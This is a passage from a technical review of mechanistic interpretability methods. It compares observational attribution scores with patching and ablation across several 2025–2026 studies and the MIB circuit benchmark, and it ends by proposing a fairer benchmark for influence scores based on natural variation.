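The interventions also gave conflicting results. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a prompt with a different answer and restored activations from the original run. On the graph problems, restoring the thoughts brought back almost none of the original behaviour. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together brought back more than any other patch in Coconut, its mixed-schedule version and CODI. The mixed-schedule model's thoughts could therefore redirect its answer, even though removing them had made the model more accurate. One possible reason for the improvement is that the early stages of the schedule use written reasoning, so removing the thoughts may return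 the model to a method that works better. A GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning scored 41.9%, close to this model's 39.1%.

Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions within each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive. On the graph problems, deleting these directions left accuracy unchanged, but strongly amplifying them changed more of the answers of Coconut and the fixed-token control than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the influence of a thought is a matter of degree. But the scaling factors went up to 100, and a response at that scale doesn't establish that the model normally uses those directions.

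### Single-pass attribution in reward models

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared patching with attribution from a single forward pass in reward models, which give each response a single score and guide the training of chat models. The attribution measures each component's direct contribution to that score. The comparison therefore tests a decomposition of one run, not natural variation, but it still shows how much attribution from an unaltered run can differ from patching results.

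Nadaf tested two models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 32 attention layers and 32 MLPs. The rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. These averages are rough because the comparison used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety). For Skywork, the individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to −0.067.

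For the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, but patching them had almost no effect. The first MLP had by far the largest patching effect. This mismatch is partly by design, since direct shares omit indirect effects.

Nadaf attributes the weak effect of the late MLPs to parallel paths that compensate for the change. That can't be the reason for the last MLP's weak effect, because only a normalisation step and the final scoring follow it. The last MLP may instead add nearly the same amount to the scores of both responses. It would then account for a large share of each score but have little effect when patched, which is the distinction Khemais draws between a component's level and its contrast.

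### Ablations that leave the information in place

An ablation may be a poor test of whether a component is necessary, even though it measures an effect directly. So when an ablation and a recorded score disagree, the score is not necessarily wrong.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examines a common test in which researchers fit a probe, delete the direction it found, and measure how much the model's task accuracy falls. They usually interpret a large drop as evidence that the model needs the information the probe detects, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Both interpretations assume that deleting the direction removed the information.

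Jiang checked this by fitting a new probe to the altered activations. The models were small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models, an alternative to transformers that keeps a running state. Their tasks included tracking whether a string so far contained an odd number of ones (parity) and how deeply brackets were nested. Across 15 combinations of model and task, with four training runs each, 58 of the 60 new probes had an accuracy within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced some models' task accuracy by close to a third, while the new probe was as accurate as the old one.

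In this bracket result, the deleted direction has low conditional influence, yet ablating it harms the model. The remaining directions already predict the nesting depth, so the deleted direction adds nothing to them. But the model's later layers depend on that direction, or at least on the format in which it encodes the information. A researcher would be wrong here to use conditional influence to decide what to remove, or to conclude from the drop that the model had lost all information about depth.

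Jiang's alternative deletes one probe direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting the resulting subspace lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89 in two pretrained models, while deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03. The random control matters because the procedure can delete up to 100 of the 128 dimensions in the small models. On the bracket task, random deletions also began to harm performance beyond 32 dimensions. The method removes only information that a linear probe can detect, so nonlinearly encoded information could remain.

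An ablation can also look harmless because activations hardly vary along the chosen direction. In a pretrained Mamba model on the parity task, the probe's direction carried no more variation than a random one, and deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%. Deleting the larger subspace eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy. Jiang recommends ignoring a single-direction ablation unless the direction carries at least three times as much variation as a random one.

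A comparison can also fail because the researcher records one tensor and alters another. A Mamba block outputs two parts that must be added to get the residual stream. Recording only one of them gives the stream from a block earlier, which differs from the correct one by more than 90% of its size at the two ends of the network. The observational and interventional scores then refer to different components, so a disagreement between them is uninformative.

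### Damage from any change of the same size

Even a large drop after ablation may have little to do with what the component computed, because ablation changes the residual stream and some places in a network may be fragile to any change of that size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a control to distinguish this fragility from the effect of removing what the block computed. Where mean ablation adds a change $\delta$ to the stream, the control adds the entries of $\delta$ in shuffled order. This keeps the size and location of the change but removes its relation to what the block computed.

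MambaVision is an image classifier that combines Mamba blocks with attention. In its smallest version, tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, ablating one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled change lowered accuracy by almost exactly the same amount, with a 90% interval for the difference of −0.044 to +0.016 points. The rank correlation between the real and shuffled accuracy losses was 0.83, so most of the ranking of blocks by ablation could have come from their positions alone.

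In two attention-only classifiers, the real ablation did more damage than the shuffled one, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point in Swin-T. This confirms that the control can detect a block's specific contribution. The two ablations were nearly equal in MambaVision partly because ablating any one of its blocks does little damage. When Kousar and Zia scaled the differences by the total damage, MambaVision's accuracy difference was comparable to Swin-T's, though still far below DeiT-Small's.

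Removing all the blocks of one type, either Mamba or attention, had an effect 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the effects of removing each block alone. The shuffled controls fell far short of this, so the blocks compute something the network depends on, and single ablations underestimate its importance because other blocks compensate.

These results weaken ablation as a standard for judging predictive influence. If a component's ablation score mostly reflects its position, there is no reason to expect a score based on its activations to match, and a low correlation between the two is poor evidence against either. A better comparison, which none of these studies made, would subtract the shuffled damage from the ablation score and the random-network baseline from the predictive score.

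### The choice of replacement value

The replacement value can also change how well an ablation agrees with recorded data. Guo and colleagues repeated their comparison with mean ablation, which replaces each feature's value with its average for the task. The probe no longer predicted exactly zero for features that are inactive at the final position, because mean ablation raises them there. But among pairs with a non-negligible prediction and attribution, the signs matched less often, in 296 of 524 cases (56%) compared with 66% for zero ablation.

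Both comparisons used the same models and recorded activations. Zero ablation removes a feature only where it is active, while mean ablation also adds a little of it everywhere else, so the two measure different effects. A study could report either figure as agreement with "ablation" if it didn't name the replacement value.

### Edits outside the natural range

The remaining objection to interventions is that they create activations the network never produces. Guo and colleagues measured how much of a steering edit lay outside the span of the differences between recorded activations, and the median was over 99.9% in all four models. This is weak support for the objection because the groups of prompts they compared contained at most 11 prompts each. The differences among 11 prompts span at most ten dimensions, while the stream has 768 to 4,096 at each position, so almost any edit would lie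 outside that span. The result does show that those prompts contain very little information about how the model responds to the edit.

The size of the edit gives more useful evidence. With very small steps, the gradient predicted the response almost perfectly, even though the edits lay outside the recorded span. When Guo and colleagues added a displacement equal to a feature's maximum activation, the gradient still had the right sign in about 95 to 98% of cases for features chosen by disentangled importance. At five times that displacement, the error was more than half the size of the prediction for 65 to 74% of these features. Results from smaller edits are easier to interpret, although a failed linear approximation doesn't prove that the network has left its normal range of operation.

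Changing many features at once raises the same problem. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the separate predictions for ten features chosen by gradients summed to a 0.316 standard deviation increase in the answer's log-probability. Ablating all ten together lowered it by 0.066 standard deviations instead. Ablating single features on that prompt gave results close to the predictions.

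Blicharz and Grunwald used only donor texts of the same kind to keep the patched values realistic. They consider this a better test than mean ablation, although the patched vector still mixes two texts. Jiang also cites a 2024 warning from Makelov and colleagues that patching a subspace can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. The intervention then appears to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't ordinarily use.

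Distance from natural activations alone doesn't show whether an intervention is misleading. *reward-lens* includes a check that measures how far a patched activation lies from the distribution of natural ones, accounting for correlations between coordinates. It treats a distant activation with little effect as probably harmless, since the change may lie in directions that barely affect the later layers. A distant activation with a large effect is more suspicious because it may have triggered an unrelated circuit. The large effect could still be genuine, so a flagged result needs a second test with a replacement closer to the network's natural activations.

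## Tests on benchmark tasks and known circuits

Most comparisons between observational scores and interventions look at one component at a time. A benchmark instead tests a whole ranking of components, using the same tasks and prompts for every method. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does this for circuits. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an MIB result for a score based on natural variation. The closest evidence comes from information flow routes, which also leave the network unaltered.

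### From a ranking to a benchmark score

A method scores every component, or every edge between two components. The researcher keeps the highest-scoring share as the circuit. The benchmark pairs each prompt with a counterfactual prompt, and the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit by replacing its activations with those from the counterfactual prompt. The researcher then measures how much of the behaviour remains and repeats the test for other circuit sizes.

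The measure is faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the full network. Values above 1 occur when the ablation removes components that were reducing the logit difference.

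Two summary scores combine the results for all sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, then

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits perform the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when the circuits behave like the full model, and 0 is best.

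Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the fully ablated model has −1. A researcher tests circuits of three sizes, and the empty circuit has a faithfulness of 0 by definition.

| Share of edges kept | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its ends:

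$$\mathrm{CPR} = 0.1(0.25) + 0.4(0.875) + 0.5(1.125) \approx 0.94$$

$$\mathrm{CMD} = 0.1(0.75) + 0.4(0.375) + 0.5(0.125) \approx 0.29$$

The half-size circuit outperforms the full model here, which raises CPR but worsens CMD. If the circuit had matched the model exactly, CPR would have fallen to 0.825 and CMD would have improved to 0.175.

The benchmark uses ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. Under the trapezoidal rule, the circuit with half the edges has 40% of the weight in the score, while the six circuits with 5% or fewer have about 7% together. A method that is unusually good at finding very small circuits therefore gains little. Under the same rule, a method whose circuits recover nothing until the whole network is present scores a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, and random rankings score close to both.

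Mueller and colleagues build the circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest signed scores, and the circuits for CMD from those with the largest absolute scores. CMD is the more suitable summary score for predictive influence, which is never negative and so can't distinguish a component that supports the right answer from one that opposes it.

### Tasks and models

The benchmark has four tasks:

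- indirect object identification, with 40,000 sentences;
- arithmetic, with about 75,000 additions and subtractions of numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with 260 examples in which the prompt states the colour;
- the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions with an easy and a hard part.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Explaining how a model does a task makes sense only if the model can do it, and GPT-2 small answers 3% of the easy science questions correctly. The main results therefore cover 11 pairings of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

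Some tasks have too few prompts for a natural-variation score. The indirect object task has 10,000 training sentences, which is enough for a nonparametric estimate in a few dimensions. The colour questions have only 110 training examples, which is workable for patching but would make a nearest-neighbour estimate very noisy.

In the indirect-object circuit tests, the counterfactual prompt replaces the second mention of the repeated name with a third name. For example, "John gave a drink to" might become "Bob gave a drink to". The next word should be a name in both versions, so a head that only signals that a name comes next would produce about the same output on both. Ablating it with the counterfactual prompt would therefore change little.

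### Networks with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so researchers have to measure faithfulness instead. InterpBench, an earlier benchmark, avoids this problem by using transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit. Mueller and colleagues followed its example and trained a model to perform the indirect object task with a known circuit, so they could check the ranking of edges directly.

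They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge from outside it. For example, suppose a method ranks five edges, and the two circuit edges come first and fourth. The first circuit edge ranks above all three of the other edges and the second ranks above one, so the circuit edge is higher in four of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

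The benchmark's random baseline had an AUROC of 0.44, averaged over three random rankings. Since its expected value is 0.5, chance can evidently shift the result by several hundredths, so a small difference between methods is probably weak evidence that one is better. The test also covers only one model and one task.

### The circuit found by hand

For GPT-2 small, the usual reference is the indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand. They started from the output and used patching to trace which earlier heads influenced it. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

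| Group | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer later heads away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
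| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push against the name that the name movers copy |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the main name movers are missing |

This circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference when all the other heads were ablated. A researcher could therefore treat its 26 heads as the right answer and calculate an AUROC for any ranking of all 144 heads.

The list is a questionable standard for judging a natural-variation score, though. It came from interventions, so using it partly tests agreement with patching. Its eight backup heads are included mainly for what they do after an ablation, which recorded activations can't show. A score that ranks them low may describe the intact network correctly but would still be penalized. The list is also binary, although heads outside it affect the logit difference too, and it omits MLPs.

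### Information flow routes

Information flow routes score an edge by how much the earlier component's output resembles the total input of the later one. Write $a_u$ for the output of component $u$ and $a_v$ for the input of component $v$, which is the sum of the outputs that reach it. As adapted for the benchmark, the importance of $u$ to $v$ is

$$\mathrm{imp}(u,v) = \frac{\max\left(\|a_v\|_1 - \|a_u - a_v\|_1,\ 0\right)}{\sum_{u'} \max\left(\|a_v\|_1 - \|a_{u'} - a_v\|_1,\ 0\right)}$$

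where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Suppose two components output $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so the later component receives $(3, 1)$, which has a norm of 4. The first output is at a distance of 2 from this total, so its numerator is 2. The second is at a distance of 4, so its numerator is 0. The first component gets all the importance, even though the total would be different without the second.

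The scores of the edges into each component add up to 1, so an edge into an unimportant component can have a high score. The researcher therefore builds the circuit by starting at the logits and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to it.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average CMD over the 11 pairings of 0.60 for information flow routes and 0.10 for one form of gradient-based patching. Its table lists 0.75 for random rankings, but that row is shifted by one column, so 0.75 is the result for GPT-2 alone. The 11 random results average 0.72.

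The table below combines their averages with the AUROC results from Mueller and colleagues. The CMD for random rankings and the averages for node-level methods are calculated from the individual results. Edge attribution patching applies the gradient approximation to edges. Integrated gradients improve the approximation by averaging the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and original values.

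| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | Average CMD (lower is better) | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Node attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
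| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Information flow routes are much closer in faithfulness to random rankings than to edge attribution patching. They beat the random ranking in 8 of the 11 pairings and lost to it on indirect objects in Gemma and Llama and on the hard science questions in Llama. Their best result was on arithmetic in Llama, where their CPR of 0.89 exceeded plain edge attribution patching's 0.55.

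On the known circuit, however, information flow routes had the same AUROC as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs, the best method in the table by faithfulness. This may be a coincidence, since it comes from only one network, but it is a reason not to treat the poor CMD as proof that the routes pick out the wrong edges.

Unlike a predictive-influence score, information flow routes do not use variation across inputs or a behaviour measure. Without a behaviour measure, their formula gives the same importance whichever two answers the researcher compares. These results therefore show only that one method without interventions did poorly on faithfulness and reasonably well on a known circuit. They are not evidence for or against using natural variation to estimate influence.

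### The 2025 shared task and a later method

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for a public competition in 2025. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). None used natural variation alone.

One team averaged the scores of several methods. Its best version combined three kinds of edge attribution patching with a mask trained to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the model's behaviour. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, this version reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs.

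Another team noticed that an edge's score could be positive on some prompts and negative on others. They resampled the training data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. This gave a CMD of 0.08 or less in eight of nine pairings, but 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama, where plain edge attribution patching had given 0.09.

The remaining team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On the indirect-object task, their method had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won, because the best choice depended on the metric.

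Edin and colleagues later reported higher CPR with Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method that addresses a kind of redundancy inside attention heads. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher removes either of the first two positions, the softmax moves its weight to the other and the output is still 1. Removing both changes the output to 0. Gradients have the same problem, because the other position cancels the effect of a small change to either attention score. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input.

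GIM flattens the attention weights when it computes gradients, which approximates the effect of changing several positions together. It also ignores changes in the scale of layer normalisation and corrects for double counting in products. For example, suppose one factor is an activation of 3 multiplied by 4, and the other is the same activation multiplied by 5. Their product is $12 \times 15 = 180$. Setting the activation to zero removes 180, but the gradient formula gives 360, so GIM divides the gradient by 2.

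On the public test set, GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next best method with results in every pairing. Its average CMD of 0.07 was no better than that of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs. (The shared task used a private test set, so its figures are not directly comparable.)

### What the two faithfulness scores reward

Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it can penalize a method for scoring an edge correctly. Circuits for CMD contain the edges with the largest absolute scores, including edges that push the model away from the right answer. A method that correctly gives such an edge a large negative score adds it to the circuit early. If the edges that normally outweigh it aren't in the circuit yet, faithfulness falls and CMD gets worse.

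The objection is reasonable, but CPR has the opposite problem. GIM's CPR on indirect objects in Gemma was 3.54, so its circuits' average faithfulness score was about three and a half times the score for an exact match with the model. The circuits scored this high because they left out parts of the model that push its output away from the right answer. Such circuits are useful for finding what supports an answer, but they describe the full model poorly. Edin and colleagues also have an interest in the choice of metric, since their method leads clearly on CPR but not on CMD.

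Both scores depend on ablation, so they favour methods that predict the effects of the benchmark's particular ablation. When Mueller and colleagues used average activations instead of counterfactual ones in edge attribution patching, its average CMD rose from 0.08 to 0.19, which means worse faithfulness. They expected this because the circuits were found with one kind of ablation and tested with another. On the known circuit, the version with average activations had the slightly higher AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.73. Natural-variation scores involve no ablation, so a mismatch with the test's ablation could also lower their faithfulness, even if they ranked the right components first.

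This kind of mismatch may also explain part of the poor result for information flow routes. A head that signals that a name is due may write a large vector to the residual stream, so information flow routes score it highly and include it early. But counterfactual ablation leaves the head's output almost unchanged, so including it takes up part of the circuit's size limit without improving faithfulness. A natural-variation score would rank this head low if every prompt called for a name, so in this respect it should suit the benchmark better.

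Redundancy could also favour natural variation. The benchmark ablates everything outside the circuit together, whereas patching usually measures one edge or component at a time. Marginal influence would rank both components of the redundant pair near the top. Patching would rank them at the bottom, because ablating either one alone has no effect, and a small circuit would then exclude both and lose the behaviour.

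The results for exact edge patching suggest that the effects of individual edges can poorly predict their joint effect. On the indirect object task, this method had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen, and its AUROC on the known circuit was 0.28, worse than random. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer prompts, and it measures each edge separately. The results don't show which reason matters more.

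### Circuits that change with the sample

A reference circuit should also stay roughly the same across repeated searches. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tested this for edge attribution patching and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects, and choosing a year later than one in the prompt. In one test, the researchers created 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, then repeated the whole search on each.

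They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges are also in the other.

The circuits varied under nearly every change tested, including new samples, paraphrased prompts, different counterfactuals and different ways of averaging the scores. Even when computed exactly, the effect of a single edge varied widely between sentences of the indirect object task. Gradient approximations added error, and the cut-off between included and excluded edges turned small differences in score into different circuits. When several settings varied together on the task with years, no method produced noticeably more consistent circuits than the others.

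Overlap can be low even when the main edges are right. If many edges have scores close to the cut-off, a little noise will change which of them are included but leave the strongest in place. A circuit could also include either of two redundant edges without affecting the behaviour. A researcher who grades a new score against one published circuit would count all these differences as errors.

Variation in patching results between samples also limits how closely any method can correlate with them. Suppose two patching runs on separate samples correlate at 0.64, and their errors are independent. A score that perfectly matched the true average effects would then correlate at only $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ with either run. A comparison between predictive influence and patching should therefore include the correlation between separate patching runs.

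### A fair test for a natural-variation score

No published benchmark seems to fairly test influence estimates based on natural variation, but researchers could build one mostly from existing parts. The design below is a proposal that nobody has tried yet.

The behaviour measure has to vary with the correct answer. On the indirect object task, the usual logit difference is positive on almost every prompt, whichever name is correct. Mueller and colleagues found that position and identity are separate signals in the S-inhibition heads. Suppose one of these heads outputs +1 when the repeated name comes first in the sentence and −1 when it comes second. If the model handles both orders equally well, the head's output doesn't predict the usual measure, although it determines which name the model chooses. A better measure here is the first name's logit minus the second's, which changes sign when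 the order changes, so the head's output predicts it well.

The tests should use several networks with different tasks, each containing a circuit that the researchers chose in advance, as in InterpBench. AUROC can then be the main result and faithfulness, measured with more than one kind of ablation, a secondary one.

A predictive-influence score for heads and MLPs should also be compared with node-level patching, since a worse result than an edge-level method's would partly reflect how the benchmark counts size. The benchmark measures a circuit's size in edges, and including a component adds all of its outgoing edges. Even one whole component can exceed the limit for the smallest circuits, so Mueller and colleagues ran node attribution patching on individual coordinates of the activations. Its average CMD was still worse, at 0.39 compared with 0.08 for the edge version.

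Planted unused copies test whether a score separates components the network uses from those that only carry the same information. A researcher could add a head that computes the same output as a circuit head but writes it to extra coordinates of the residual stream. If later weights and layer normalisation ignore those coordinates, the network's behaviour doesn't change. Since an exact copy has the same recordings as the original, the copies should also vary in quality. The network is deterministic, so noise in the copies has to come from an irrelevant property of the prompt, such as which object the sentence mentions.

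Suppose the behaviour measure equals the output of one circuit head, $Y = A$, and the copy has a correlation of $\rho$ with $A$:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Marginal influence, original and copy | Conditional influence, original and copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 and 0.81 | 0.19 and 0 |
| 0.99 | 1 and 0.98 | 0.02 and 0 |

Both measures rank the original above its copy if the estimates are exact. With a limited sample, the test would show the correlation at which the estimator stops ranking them correctly. In a larger circuit, marginal influence can also wrongly rank a good copy of an important head above a less important head that the network does use.

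A single AUROC would hide this failure. Suppose a network has 4 circuit components, 4 unused copies and 12 unrelated components, and a score ranks the circuit components and the copies equally, above everything else. Pairing each circuit component with each non-circuit component gives 64 pairs. The circuit component ranks higher in the 48 pairs with unrelated components and ties in the 16 pairs with copies. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 56/64, or 0.875, even though the score can't distinguish the circuit components from the unused copies. The researcher should therefore separately report the AUROC for circuit components against copies alone, which is 0.5 here.

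Planted backups need different treatment depending on when they are active. If two components always do the same work together, both belong in the reference circuit, and the researcher should confirm this by ablating them together. A method then gets credit for finding a pair that single ablations miss. A silent backup outputs zero until another component fails, so neither recordings of the intact network nor ablating the backup alone will reveal it. It should be scored separately, so that missing it doesn't lower a method's main score.

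The test should also include the random-network control, with components ranked by how far their scores exceed those from random weights. If the random network's activations alone recover the planted circuit better than chance, part of the apparent success does not come from learning. It is also useful to rank the components by layer number, because any score that rises with depth will look accurate if the circuit is mostly in the late layers.

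The researcher should run every method on the same prompts and repeat the test on several subsets drawn without replacement, since duplicated prompts inflate nearest-neighbour scores. The comparison should also include the variance of each component's activation and the $R^2$ of a linear regression as simple observational baselines. If a nonparametric score doesn't improve on the linear one, the extra prompts it needs are hard to justify.
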